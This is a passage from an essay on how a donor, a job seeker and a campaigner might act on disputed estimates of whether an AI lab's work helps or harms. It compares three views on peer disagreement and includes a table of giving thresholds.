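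Having to choose doesn't give someone a reason to pick one option over another. DiGiovanni thinks some people who work on AI risk should say they have no idea whether an ideal version of themselves would approve of their work, but that nobody has offered them a better option. He expects people who admit this to be more open to a better option if one comes along.

### A donor, a job seeker and a campaigner

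A donor who has studied the arguments puts a lab's chance of helping at 80%, and an equally good judge puts it at 30%. The three views on disagreement give her different limits on how large the lab's possible harm can be:

| View | Probability she uses | When she should give |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the peer | 55% | If the harm would be less than 1.2 times the benefit |
| Hold a range | 30% to 80% | Clearly, if the harm would be less than 0.4 times the benefit; clearly not, if it would be more than 4 times |
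| Follow the arguments | 80% | If the harm would be less than 4 times the benefit |

All three views may lead to approving a modest safety grant with little downside, but they are likely to lead to different decisions on an investment that could speed up a race. If she holds a range and the harm falls between her two limits, she can decide on other grounds, such as whether she can trade with an opposing donor. The 80% in the last row applies only to someone who has worked through the arguments.

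For a job seeker who puts the chance that a job helps near 55%, how well she would do the work can matter as much as the odds. If the possible good and harm are the same size, a job with a 55% chance of helping is worth as much as one with a 60% chance, provided she would be twice as effective in the first job. Karnofsky similarly thinks people should put a lot of weight on where they will be happy, partly because it is better for the community to spread out a little.

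If she holds a range of estimates, she may take a job at the lab or join the campaign against it. But she should be wary of spending three years on one and then three on the other without having learned anything in between, because the second could undo the first even though each choice was permissible. If she follows the arguments and they favour the lab, she can take the job with a clear conscience. She should still write down before she starts what would make her leave, because that will be harder to judge once her friends and her salary depend on staying.

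A campaigner has to think more about the unilateralist's curse, since one group's stunt can change how politicians treat everyone who worries about AI. If he gives his critics' views equal weight, he should consult them before doing anything he can't take back. If he has a range of estimates of whether his work helps or hurts, he should look for demands that do well at both ends of it. A treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have signed is a better candidate than a ban in one country.

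If he thinks the arguments should settle the question, he can keep telling the public that AI companies must stop, however many strategists disagree. But even if he is right about a pause, he could be wrong about tactics, and other groups will share the consequences if a protest goes badly. He can let those groups vote on the protest without changing his opinion.
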